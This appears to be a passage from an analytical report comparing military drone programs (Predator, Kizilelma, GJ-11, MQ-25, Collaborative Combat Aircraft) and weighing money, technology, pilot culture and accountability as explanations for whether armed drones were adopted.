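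During the 1999 Kosovo war, commanders could watch a Serbian tank on the Predator drone's video but had to talk pilots toward it by describing roads and buildings. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) recounts that the Air Force ordered a laser designator for the drone that April and wanted it within three weeks. The laser let the Predator mark a target for another aircraft to bomb, which was still a support role.

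Jumper, who had commanded American air forces in Europe during the war, then wanted to remove the need for the other aircraft. He announced his plan to arm the Predator on May 1, 2000, when the Air Force owned only 16 and expected to buy 48 in all by the end of 2003, according to Air & Space's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. In June he ordered an office called Big Safari to fit it with the Hellfire, an Army missile that helicopters already carried.

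Big Safari was exempt from most of the Pentagon's usual process of studies, requirements and formal reviews. It aimed for what its staff called "the 80 percent solution" and delivered it quickly. It also worked out how a crew in the United States could fly the drone over Afghanistan by satellite link. UCLASS, by contrast, spent almost five years in the ordinary requirements process without reaching a contract to build the aircraft.

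The CIA wanted missiles on the Predator because, in the fall of 2000, crews twice thought they saw Osama bin Laden on video from unarmed Predators, but officials could not organize a strike in time. On October 7, 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew operating a Predator from the parking lot of CIA headquarters fired a Hellfire missile near a compound to which they had followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. It destroyed a vehicle and killed two men, whom officials assumed to be bodyguards.

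Few people had expected this. In June 2000, the month of Jumper's order, Thomas Ehrhard completed a dissertation that questioned the Predator's long-term future because it had "so many combat limitations." Eight years later, he and Robert Work argued for a carrier strike drone. His doubts about the Predator's reliability were well founded, and Pentagon testers shared them for years. The Air Force armed the Predator anyway because it met an urgent need well enough.

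The Predator got weapons despite being unreliable, while the Pentagon retired the X-47B after successful landings. This is a problem for a simple version of the technology explanation. But the Predator's task was much easier. It flew where air defenses were absent or weak, a person chose each target, and both the aircraft and the missile already existed. This was one of the easiest armed missions, and the technology explanation predicts that those will come first.

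The Predator also shows the limits of the culture explanation, since Jumper, a fighter pilot himself, had the drone armed without an outsider forcing him to. The Air Force Association, which has an interest in showing the service as innovative, published Whittle's study, but the dates and orders support him on this point. However, the Air Force had only 16 Predators, so arming them did not threaten fighter squadrons.

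Concerns about accountability did not prevent the change, perhaps partly because a crew still decided when to fire. Caitlin Lee's study of the Predator stressed conflicting norms inside the Air Force. Jumper's order shows that a commander with authority, money and a war behind him could settle such a conflict quickly.

### Turkey and China

The Kizilelma challenges the pattern more directly, because Turkey intended it as a jet-powered combat aircraft from the start. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service* reports that its manufacturer, Baykar, delivered the first three to Turkey's forces on November 19, 2026, and called it the world's first unmanned fighter jet in operational service. President Erdoğan confirmed that the aircraft had joined the armed forces.

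Baykar developed the Kizilelma quickly, showing the design in July 2021 and flying the first aircraft in December 2022. *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, cites 600 test and training flights and says the company paid for the whole project itself. In November 2025 Baykar reported that a Kizilelma had shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile.

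Turkey had an unusual need for such an aircraft. The United States expelled it from the F-35 program in 2019 because it had bought Russian air defense missiles. The navy was then building an assault ship, the Anadolu, and had hoped to fly a version of the F-35 from it. Baykar designed the Kizilelma to use the ship's short deck. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) links the delivery to the government's effort to maintain air deterrence.

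This is one of the conditions under which armed drones should succeed if the money explanation is right. Work could speed up purchases of the F-35C when he needed stealth quickly, but Turkey could not buy a stealth fighter from anyone. Turkey still wanted crewed fighters. It was developing its own, the Kaan, and agreed in 2025 to buy Typhoons. The drone would add to these aircraft, and the government did not have to pay to develop it.

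The culture explanation can also account for the Kizilelma. It predicts that strike drones will advance sooner where a determined outsider pushes for them, and Selçuk Bayraktar, Baykar's chairman, fits that description. He is an engineer outside the air force and is married to one of Erdoğan's daughters. He had the money to build the drone without first persuading a committee of officers, and he had political support when it was ready. UCLASS had no comparable champion.

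Three Kizilelmas are a small start, and most public information about their performance comes from Baykar, which wants to export them. Acceptance tests cannot show how well the aircraft would survive modern air defenses or keep working under heavy jamming. The Kizilelma shows that a country can put an armed combat drone into service, but it is too early to conclude that the technical doubts about such aircraft were mistaken.

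China's GJ-11 looks more like the aircraft the US Navy wanted in 2011. It is a tailless, stealthy jet with internal weapons bays, and the prototype first flew in November 2013. China showed the GJ-11 in a military parade in October 2019. A similar drone adapted for ships appeared in the September 2025 parade. The organizers said they had chosen that parade's equipment from weapons in active service. Two months later, the Chinese air force released video of a GJ-11 flying with two crewed aircraft, a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D jamming aircraft.

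If the GJ-11 was already in service by then, Baykar's claim to be first depends on calling the Kizilelma a fighter and the GJ-11 something else. China does not publish how many GJ-11s it has, how often they fly or who decides when they attack, so their readiness in late 2026 is harder to judge than the Kizilelma's delivery.

The GJ-11 weakens the argument that a service with a crewed stealth fighter has no reason to build a stealthy drone as well. China continued with both after its crewed fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. Its military budget was growing rapidly, and it faced no spending caps like Washington's that would have forced a choice between them. China was preparing to fight American carriers and bases, while American forces were still mostly fighting opponents without modern air defenses. Money and an obvious military need may have been enough to keep both Chinese programs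 going.

The drone's appearance with crewed aircraft fits both the technology and culture explanations. But a published video shows only what the air force chose to display, and the drone could also be training to attack alone.

### Ten American programs compared

In his dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, Robert Grant studied ten programs to find out why the services had not adopted the most capable drones "despite abundant material resources, mature technology, and operational need." Because it is easy to choose individual cases that favor one explanation, he tried to avoid this bias by applying the same questions to all ten.

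Grant studied two services in one country so that national culture and access to technology would be roughly the same in every case. He covered 1991 to 2015, a period that included both peace and war. He left out small drones, the Army's programs and most purely experimental aircraft to focus on drones large enough to compete with crewed aircraft.

He rated each drone high, medium or low on autonomy, flight performance, mission, technical sophistication and payload, then took what he called a subjective average.

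| Overall score | Air Force | Navy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | DarkStar, X-45 | X-47, UCLASS | The services adopted none of the four |
| Medium | Global Hawk, Reaper | Fire Scout, Triton | The services adopted all four, the Reaper most strongly |
| Low | Predator | Pioneer | Both flew in wartime operations |

In Grant's terms, a service adopts a technology weakly if it uses the technology without changing its own main job or identity, as the Air Force did with intercontinental missiles. Adoption is strong if the technology changes a core part of the service, as aircraft carriers did for the Navy.

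He then traced each program's history through documents and interviews to test four hypotheses, which concerned outside threats, support from institutions such as Congress and industry, the service's culture, and wider social attitudes to war. Wherever a service adopted a drone, he found a military need, steady funding, and mature technology. Institutional factors had the strongest influence overall, ahead of culture.

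Programs needed steady funding, though not necessarily a lot of it. When a program lost much of its money for more than a year, officials always changed its requirements or their expectations of it. Much the same happened to UCLASS after 2012, which suggests that budget cuts can change an aircraft's purpose without ending the program.

Grant also found evidence that the United States had little urgent need for a stealthy combat drone for most of the period. In 1996 GAO concluded that potential enemies' aircraft and air defenses were not a serious threat to American air power. In its 2006 review, the Pentagon expected the need for aircraft that could get through advanced defenses to become pressing only around 2025. Officials who doubted the need would have found the X-45's cost and technical risk harder to accept.

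DarkStar is the most useful of the ten cases for separating the explanations. It was a stealthy surveillance drone with no weapons, so it could not make a mistaken attack and posed no direct threat to fighter pilots. The Pentagon set a price limit of $10 million per aircraft. The first aircraft crashed on its second flight, in April 1996, and by December 1998 the estimated price had reached $13.7 million. The Pentagon canceled the program the next month. Cost and technical problems alone could therefore cause an advanced drone to fail, even in a support role.

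The other three high-scoring drones are less helpful because they were at once costly, technically difficult and closest to pilots' most valued missions. We cannot tell which of these problems stopped them from a score that combines stealth, autonomy and payload. Need is also easier to recognize in hindsight. Ehrhard knew the Predator well and still doubted the armed version in 2000, though it now seems like an answer to an obvious problem.

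Grant also acknowledged that he had to judge the strength of each influence himself, and that he chose several of his Navy interviewees because they were available at his school. He conceded that his opening question was partly mistaken, since some of the technology in the high-scoring drones was less mature than he had assumed.

One of those interviews provides rare evidence for the accountability explanation. A Navy captain named McCabe described a strong consensus that any armed drone had to be foolproof and keep a person in control. He said most military professionals found such an aircraft unacceptable because its link could be lost. This supports the idea that accountability worries made a deep-strike drone harder to justify, but it is one officer's recollection, and he does not connect those worries to a particular decision about UCLASS.

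### The cases side by side

The table compares eight cases with what each explanation predicts. "Mixed" means that only part of the case fits the explanation.

| Case | What happened | Money | Technology | Pilot culture | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Firebee | In storage by 1979 | Fits | Mixed | Mixed | No evidence |
| DarkStar | Canceled in 1999 | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
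| X-45 | Air Force left in 2006 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | No evidence |
| Taranis | No successor; small jamming drones from 2025 | Fits | Mixed | Mixed | Does not fit |
| nEUROn | Armed drone to fly with the Rafale from about 2033 | Mixed | Mixed | Fits | No evidence |
| Predator | Surveillance drone armed by 2001 | Fits | Fits | Mixed | Fits as a limit on software |
| Kizilelma | First three delivered in November 2026 | Fits | Unclear | Mixed | No evidence |
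| GJ-11 | Shown flying with crewed jets in 2025 | Mixed | Unclear | Unclear | No evidence |

Money is the explanation that fits the most cases, but comparisons like this one favor it because budget records exist for almost every program and records of motives for only a few. It is also hard to disprove, since it can fit both expensive failures and cheap successes, so the cases it only partly fits are more informative. The Pentagon moved the X-45's money to a similar Navy program, and China paid for both a stealthy drone and a crewed stealth fighter. In both cases, what officials thought they needed mattered at least as much as the price.

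Pilot culture rarely explains a whole case. It better explains why drones return as companions to crewed fighters, as France plans for its new drone and China has shown with the GJ-11. Accountability explains none of the cancellations. The best evidence for its influence is the Predator, which the Air Force armed while leaving every decision to fire to a person.

The eight cases are not a random sample. They include well-known failures and a few conspicuous successes but omit other programs, such as Russia's S-70, a large combat drone that has flown with crewed fighters. The cases are also not independent. Britain and France shared a project, the X-45 and X-47 shared a budget, and engineers everywhere could study the American tests. The eight cases may therefore provide only five or six independent pieces of evidence about money.

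Secrecy is a more serious limit because it hides some kinds of program more than others. A government can continue work in secret after cancelling a public demonstration, but it cannot easily hide a tanker that operates from a carrier every day. Public evidence therefore tends to make support drones look more common than they are. If the Air Force continued the X-45's work in a classified program, its exit in 2006 was not a retreat from combat drones.

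## Did the tanker open the way to armed carrier drones?

As of late 2026, the tanker has only partly opened the way to armed carrier drones. The MQ-25 program has given the Navy a control system that later carrier drones can use, and installation on ships has begun. But the tanker is about five years late and costs far more than its supporters expected in 2016, and no armed drone flies from an American carrier.

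### From contract to first flight

The Navy chose Boeing to build the tanker on August 30, 2018. NAVAIR's *Navy awards Boeing $805.3 million contract to design, build MQ-25A Stingray* describes a fixed-price contract for four aircraft, with service to begin by 2024. The $805.3 million was a ceiling, so Boeing would have to pay for most overruns.

Boeing already had its own demonstrator, T1, which first flew in 2019. On June 4, 2021, it passed fuel to a Super Hornet, which Defense Daily's *Boeing Wins $47 Million Contract To Start First MQ-25 LRIP* describes as the first time an unmanned aircraft refueled a crewed fighter. T1 later refueled an E-2D radar plane and an F-35C. The Navy also tested it on the flight deck of the USS George H.W. Bush, according to Army Recognition.

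The tanker drone T1 refueled a fighter less than three years after the contract, but its flights gave little idea of how long Boeing would need to build the Navy's version. *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, notes that T1 differed from the aircraft the Navy had ordered in its internal structure, fuel system, communications and computer networks, and that Boeing flew it from a Boeing ground station.

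The Navy had expected its own aircraft to fly in 2021 but did not receive the first one until May 2025. It flew for two hours on April 25, 2026, from an airport near St. Louis. Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026) reported that the Navy's budget papers of the same week gave February 2029 as the new date for first service. The date had already moved from 2024 to 2026 and then to 2027. (The Congressional Research Service counts a delay of four years because it starts from an official target of 2025.)

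The Pentagon blamed the earlier delays on problems in designing and building the aircraft and on the pandemic's effect on Boeing's suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also lists problems with wire testing, vibration monitoring and parts approval. Boeing's machinists in St. Louis were also on strike from August to November 2025, which the program office expects to delay the remaining test aircraft by seven months.

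If the technology explanation were right, the tanker's development should have been fairly smooth, and it has not been. But most of the reported problems involve wiring, parts and suppliers, and arose before the aircraft had flown, so they are evidence of trouble with construction rather than with the flight software. A strike drone would also have needed stealth coatings, weapons bays and combat sensors, so it would probably have arrived even later. The tanker's delays therefore support Robert Work's 2015 judgment that the F-35C was the faster way to get stealth onto carriers.

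### Production before testing

The Navy originally planned to test its own aircraft before deciding whether to start production. When the first delivery slipped, it moved the production decision earlier. By August 2022, it intended to approve production before receiving any aircraft of the final design, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ‑25 Stingray Program* (2023). It also planned to declare the tanker ready for service before operational testing, in which Navy crews try out an aircraft under realistic conditions.

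In place of those tests, the Navy planned to use data from T1's flights between 2019 and 2021. DOT&E called that inadequate, partly because nobody had designed the flights for the purpose and its staff had not observed them. The inspector general warned the Navy in January 2023 that problems discovered late could force expensive changes. The Navy's acquisition chief declined to wait, promised to record the risks, and called the MQ-25 a critical step toward making 60 percent of carrier air wings unmanned by 2040.

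Further production delays then pushed the decision back anyway. The Navy approved production on May 19, 2026, when its aircraft had flown once. Satam (2026), in *U.S. Navy's MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight*, reported that the second flight came more than two months after the first, and that the aircraft raised and lowered its landing gear in the air for the first time. On September 14 the Navy awarded Boeing a $562 million contract. Seapower Magazine's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) says it covers three aircraft and some parts for later ones. The Navy had planned to include options for three more aircraft and then five, according to Lobeda (2026), in *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*.

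GAO expects development testing to continue until early 2028 and cybersecurity testing until October 2028. If the tests uncover a serious fault, Boeing may have to modify aircraft it has already built. In its report for fiscal year 2025, the testing office said it had too little data to judge whether the MQ-25 would be effective, reliable or able to survive.

The Navy's haste to field the tanker suggests that naval aviators were not trying to slow down every kind of drone. The director of the air warfare staff, which is responsible for fighters, planned to declare the tanker ready before its operational tests. But the tanker relieves fighter pilots of a chore, so their support for it is weak evidence of how they would treat an attack drone.

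### What the tanker costs

Estimates of the tanker's price cover different things, so the table shows what each includes.

| Estimate | What it covers | Total | Per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, cited by POGO in 2016 | Purchase of 72 aircraft | $7.2 billion | $100 million |
| Inspector general, 2023 | Development, purchase and construction for 76 | $16.5 billion | about $217 million |
| GAO, 2026 | Development and purchase for 76 | $16.6 billion | $218 million |
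| Pentagon, April 2026 | Development, purchase and construction for 76 | $19.4 billion | $255.8 million |

The closest match to POGO's $100 million is the flyaway cost, which Aviation Today (2026) found listed at more than $166 million in the Navy's budget papers. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Early aircraft usually cost more than later ones, so the price may fall, but the Navy does not know the tanker's costs well. GAO reports that the fixed-price contract left officials without data on what Boeing spends to build each one. Some components have become obsolete before the tanker has entered service, and the program was still dealing with five such cases in early 2026.

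For comparison, the Pentagon's 2012 cost limit for UCLASS worked out at $50 million to $75 million per aircraft. Even if prices have risen 40 percent since then, that would be at most $105 million today. The tanker, which officials chose because they could afford it, now costs far more than that, although UCLASS might well have exceeded its limit too.

The tanker has also lost its price advantage over extra fighters. At $166 million each, 76 tankers cost $12.6 billion. After a 30 percent allowance for inflation since 2017, the same money would buy about 105 Super Hornets, or nearly 12 for each of nine air wings. The tanker is the better buy on purchase price alone only if refueling uses more than one fighter in four, and POGO estimated the total share at one in four. The comparison again leaves out crews and deck space for the extra fighters.

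Work may still have been right that a stealthy strike drone was unaffordable, since it would probably have gone over budget too. But the tanker was supposed to be cheap enough to leave money for a more ambitious drone later. In 2016 the Navy expected to spend $2.16 billion on the tanker over its first five years. For fiscal year 2027 alone, it requested $1.75 billion for the MQ-25, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026).

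The Pentagon had also tried to keep the program simple by limiting it to two key performance parameters instead of the usual six, but the aircraft was still neither quick nor cheap to build.

### How people control the tanker

Operators plan the mission and send commands from consoles in a control station, but they do not steer the aircraft. Its software runs the engine and flight controls, guides the aircraft along the planned route, and handles taxiing, takeoff and landing on command. Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026) describes a first flight in which the aircraft "autonomously executes its predetermined mission plan." This autonomy covers flying, and the tanker's main job does not require the software to choose a target.

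The MQ-25 trails its refueling hose from a pod under its left wing, the same type of pod that Super Hornets carry. The Navy wants each tanker to deliver at least 14,000 pounds (6,400 kilograms) of fuel 500 nautical miles (930 kilometers) from the ship.

Lockheed Martin wrote the control software, and the Navy combines it with its own radios and networks. The station has versions for ships and for bases ashore, and a mobile one for carriers without the full installation. The Navy installed its first station on the George H.W. Bush in 2024, and in 2026 the Theodore Roosevelt became the first fully operational carrier able to work with the MQ-25.

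On October 19, 2026, the Navy announced that a control station aboard the USS Ronald Reagan, under way in the Pacific, had controlled an MQ-25 in Illinois. The link ran more than 2,100 miles (3,400 kilometers) through a network of satellites in low orbit. It is unclear whether the aircraft was flying. The Navy's text, published by Seapower Magazine as *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), says only that the aircraft was at Boeing's plant, while *MQ-25A Stingray Remotely Controlled from USS Ronald Reagan* (Satam, 2026) says it took off from there. Either way, the test showed that a carrier at sea could command the aircraft through the equipment the fleet will use.

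The harder tests at sea are still to come. The Navy plans to move the aircraft to its test base at Patuxent River, Maryland, to prepare for carrier landings. Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* reported in October that Boeing was preparing to test precision landing and flight in the airspace around a carrier. A month later, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* described preparations for the aircraft's first trip to a ship. D'Urso (2026) reported in *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz* that T1 had been aboard the carrier during a fleet exercise that summer. But the Navy's own version had yet to land on a carrier, which the X-47B had done more than thirteen years earlier.

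### What a later drone could reuse

Supporters of the tanker can point to the equipment and experience it leaves behind, but how much these would help depends on the kind of armed drone the Navy wants. The table covers the most demanding case, a stealthy aircraft that attacks targets in defended airspace.

| Part of the program | Useful for a stealthy strike drone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control stations and their software | Mostly | The Navy intends them for all its carrier drones |
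| Data links | Partly | An enemy would try to jam them |
| Deck procedures and trained crews | Mostly | Any carrier drone has to share the deck with crewed aircraft |
| Landing software | Partly | A tailless aircraft handles differently near the ship |
| Airframe | Hardly at all | The Navy did not ask for stealth |
| Finding targets and releasing weapons | No | The tanker does not attack |

The control stations are the most valuable item. Carriers have little spare room, and installing the stations takes time in port. If the Navy finishes this work for the tanker, the next drone will arrive on ships that already have consoles, antennas and trained operators. DOT&E also describes the MQ-25 as a way to mature technologies for later drones that would have to keep up with new threats.

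This argument for choosing a tanker is weaker than it looks, because the Navy had already begun the work for UCLASS and would also have continued it for an armed drone. Most of the program's money also goes to procurement, which carries over least. Procurement accounts for $12.6 billion of the inspector general's $16.5 billion estimate, presumably mostly for tankers.

The critics were right that the tanker's airframe was unsuited to defended airspace. Martinage had warned that stealth had to be designed in from the start, and the Navy's two main requirements gave Boeing no reason to sacrifice fuel for stealth. The pod under the wing would reflect radar even if the rest of the aircraft did not. A drone that could operate in defended airspace would need a new design, and its engineers could learn more about landing it on a ship from the tailless X-47B than from the tanker.

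### Sensors, jamming and weapons

The tanker can be given other roles without being stealthy. Surveillance is already its official secondary role, and the Navy expects it to find and report ships as part of the funded program.

Amir (2026), in *Boeing is turning the MQ-25 Stingray drone into an electronic warfare heavyweight*, reported that the MQ-25 would get new radio and encryption hardware, but noted that the Navy's reporting does not indicate that it will be able to jam. Better radios could help the tanker relay data for other aircraft, another support role.

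Boeing is also developing software that would let the crew of another aircraft command the MQ-25 over Link 16, the radio network that American and allied forces use to share tactical data. In October 2026 it announced a successful trial in which two small crewed planes stood in for the drone and a fighter. It plans to install the software on the MQ-25 and the Super Hornet after more tests. A fighter pilot could then redirect a tanker without going through the ship. The same kind of link would let a pilot assign a target to an armed drone, so the software may become one of the tanker program's more useful contributions to combat aircraft.

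The proposal to arm the tanker has come mainly from its manufacturer. At a naval trade show in April 2024, Boeing displayed a model of the MQ-25 with long-range anti-ship missiles under its wings. The drone could fire these missiles from outside the range of a ship's defenses, so stealth would matter much less. This is more practical than turning the tanker into a bomber, but the model was only advertising. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the MQ-25's missions as refueling and surveillance, with no mention of weapons. Aviation Week's November article said the program was looking at expanded roles, but that is not a funded plan. Every tanker carrying missiles would also be one fewer available to refuel fighters.

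### The Navy's plans for the rest of the air wing

The tanker alone cannot bring the Navy's air wings close to 60 percent unmanned. The Navy plans to buy 67 operational MQ-25s, about seven for each of its nine air wings, which have more than 60 aircraft each. Under its latest budget plan, it will have ordered only 32 by the end of fiscal year 2031. To reach the 60 percent goal by 2040, it would have to buy several hundred other drones and retire many crewed aircraft.

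Those other drones would presumably include a naval version of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an unmanned aircraft that flies with crewed fighters and carries out tasks their pilots assign. In 2025 the Navy hired Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman to design concepts for a carrier-based CCA, with Lockheed Martin working on its controls. This is the clearest sign that the tanker could lead to other carrier drones, because the Navy can build on the control system that Lockheed Martin developed for the MQ-25. But the naval CCA is still only a concept, and the tanker took almost eight years to get from contract to first flight.

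The Navy's leaders have also been reconsidering what they want. In September 2025 the Secretary of the Navy paused all new decisions and contracts for robotic and autonomous systems while officials drew up a plan, which was still unfinished in January 2026. GAO mentions the pause in its assessment of an unmanned ship, but the order was broad enough to cover new carrier drones. In August 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Chief Wants 'Tailorable' Role for Uncrewed Aircraft* reported that the Navy still wanted more drones in its air wings, but that its top officer favored a different approach from before. "Tailorable" suggests that the number and type of drones would vary between deployments, which would be hard to combine with a fixed target of 60 percent.

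Meanwhile the Navy has continued to seek F/A-XX, the crewed successor to the Super Hornet. By 2025 companies had submitted designs for it, while the carrier CCA was still at the concept stage. The Pentagon's civilian leaders slowed F/A-XX that year, requesting only $74 million because they doubted that industry could develop it and the Air Force's new fighter at the same time. Congress disagreed and, in its July 2025 budget law, added $750 million to speed up F/A-XX and $100 million to speed up production of the MQ-25.

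The pilot-culture explanation predicts that the Navy would buy another crewed fighter before an independent strike drone, while the money explanation predicts that it would return to the strike drone once it had the funds and the experience. The 2025 law gave more extra money to the crewed fighter than to the tanker. But lawmakers chose that split, and the Navy still lacks the experience, since it has never operated a drone squadron from a carrier. It also has to replace its Super Hornets, and no drone in development could do all their work.

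Michael Horowitz feared that the Navy would lose 25 years by building the tanker. If the MQ-25 enters service in February 2029 as planned, 13 of those years will have passed.

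## What the return of armed drones shows

The US Air Force left J-UCAS in 2006 to work on a bomber. In June 2026 it signed contracts for the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, at least 150 unmanned jets that can fire air-to-air missiles. Each of the four explanations suggests a different reason for the change. Drones may have become cheap enough, or their software good enough. Pilots may have accepted a drone that works under their direction, or officials may have settled who authorizes a shot.

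### Two aircraft for one job

General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and the newer company Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury. GovConWire, a news site about government contracts, explains that F stands for fighter and Q for uncrewed. The Y marks a prototype and does not appear in the names of production aircraft.

The two companies started from different designs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), General Atomics developed its aircraft from an experimental drone that favored endurance over speed. The Fury came from a smaller company that Anduril bought in 2023. Rogoway writes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) that the Fury's designers first meant it to play the enemy in pilot training. General Atomics's Vengeance has some stealthy features and can carry missiles internally,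 while the Fury carries them only under its wings, where they reflect radar.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* dates the contracts to June 17, 2026, and says the companies are to build the 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Ryan (2026) reports in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that by the end of July, the first Fury from Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing.

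Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that in September the Air Force raised its goal to at least 500 aircraft by 2032. That would mean buying roughly 120 to 175 a year after the first 150. The fiscal 2027 budget request would pay for about 40, so the larger goal is still mostly an intention.

That request was the first to include money for buying CCA in quantity. Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) lists $996.5 million for aircraft and $150 million toward the following year's purchases. The Air Force also asked for about $1.37 billion for research and development, up from $827 million the year before.

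### Cheaper than a fighter, dearer than planned

In 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that each CCA would cost $25 million to $30 million. The F-35s the Pentagon had recently bought cost $80 million to $110 million each, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Kendall's estimate fits the Air Force's aim of paying about a third as much for a CCA as for a crewed fighter.

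The price may have fallen since then. *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites Colonel Timothy Helfrich, a program official, as saying the service was beating Kendall's goal. The magazine calculated that the 2027 money would buy around 40 aircraft if the price dropped below $25 million, though the money also has to cover some spare parts. At $25 million each, the Navy could buy six CCA for the flyaway cost of one MQ-25. This comparison makes the CCA look better than it should, because the tanker has to survive carrier landings and lift a large load of fuel.

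But the CCA costs far more than its planners first wanted. An Air Force research project that led to it aimed for an aircraft costing $3 million. Kendall strongly opposed a House attempt to restore that target. J-UCAS had also started as a cheap program and become more expensive. CSIS warned in 2024 that the Air Force's habit of designing expensive aircraft could drive up the CCA's cost too, through a series of small improvements that each seemed worth the money.

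The Air Force has tried to prevent this by giving the companies more freedom. Lieutenant General Richard Moore, who oversaw its plans, said in 2024 that the service wanted to ask industry what was possible without first "constraining it with a requirement." The UCLASS cost limit had favored long endurance. The CCA companies, however, could give up endurance or an internal weapons bay to save money, and Anduril left out the bay.

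### How a pilot assigns a task

The Air Force has not published a full account of how a CCA will work in combat. Its tests and statements suggest this sequence:

1. The fighter pilot chooses a task on a tablet in the cockpit. In a test with an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, the tasks included flying to a set point, patrolling an area and engaging an enemy aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force pairs F-22 fighter with MQ-20 combat drone*.
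2. A data link carries the order to the drone.
3. The drone's "mission autonomy" software works out how to carry out the order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* gives the example of finding a new route around a no-fly zone.
4. If the task involves a weapon, a person decides whether to fire it.
5. The drone's software runs the firing sequence within limits the pilot has set.
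6. The missile steers itself to the target with its own radar in the last part of its flight, as it does when a crewed fighter fires it.

U.S. Air Force policy reserves every decision to release a weapon from a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) for a human operator. The service's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programs, said the aircraft could run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

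The two statements are compatible, but whether a drone needs the Pentagon's senior review depends on the parameters the pilot sets. A drone is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 if the pilot picks out one enemy aircraft and lets the drone fire once it is close enough. If the pilot instead marked out an area and let the drone attack any enemy aircraft that entered it, the drone would need the review. The Air Force's statement rules out this second arrangement for now.

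CSIS judged that turning a CCA into an autonomous weapon might take only a "relatively minor software update," but that getting the approvals would be much harder. As of 2024, the government had not said whether the CCA would go through the review.

The policy also depends on a working link, because it requires the operator to keep command of the aircraft at all times. A CCA that loses contact during a fight cannot receive permission to fire. Flying near the fighter reduces this risk but limits how far ahead the pilot can send the drone.

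### Who supplies the software

The Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft. In February 2026 it named Collins Aerospace as the supplier for the YFQ-42A's tests and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A's. In June it gave six-year contracts to those two companies and to Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. It can buy a license from any of the six while the contracts last. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins also received the first options for production.

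This works only if the software can move from one aircraft to another. The Air Force owns a set of technical standards meant to allow that, and there is some evidence that they work. *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that each of two competing software packages has flown both companies' aircraft, and that a YFQ-44A once used two systems in a single flight.

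A promise to improve the aircraft later is more believable than it was for UCLASS because the software is separate, and replacing software is much easier than reshaping an airframe. The Air Force can buy aircraft that do simple tasks now and give them harder ones later if their sensors and computers are good enough.

### What the tests have shown

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 27, 2025 | First flight of the YFQ-42A | Flight testing began |
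| October 2025 | First flight of the YFQ-44A | Flight testing began |
| October 21, 2025 | F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 by tablet | First cockpit control of a drone in the CCA effort |
| February 2026 (announced) | YFQ-42A flew with Collins software | Followed a ground operator's commands for over four hours |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile from under its wing | Live missile, digital target |
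| Early October 2026 | F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A | Software carried out simulated combat tasks |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay | Live missile, digital target |

Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes an October 2025 flight that let the Air Force practice with the cockpit equipment before it had a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) ready. A year later, an F-22 pilot commanded a CCA in flight. D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) notes that both CCA models had flown beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters had not controlled them.

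In both missile tests, the target existed only as data. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force first flew the aircraft with inert missiles to check its handling and its data connection to the weapon. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told reporters in London that the July test went beyond a launch because the missile locked on to its target and tracked it (TechNews, *進度扳回一城，Anduril YFQ-44A 成功實彈試射 AIM-120*, 2026). The tracking presumably relied on simulated data.

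The Air Force has shown in separate tests that an F-22 pilot can give a CCA a task and that a CCA can fire a missile on an operator's command. It has not yet announced a test in which a fighter pilot directs a CCA to shoot down a real aircraft.

### Australia's MQ-28

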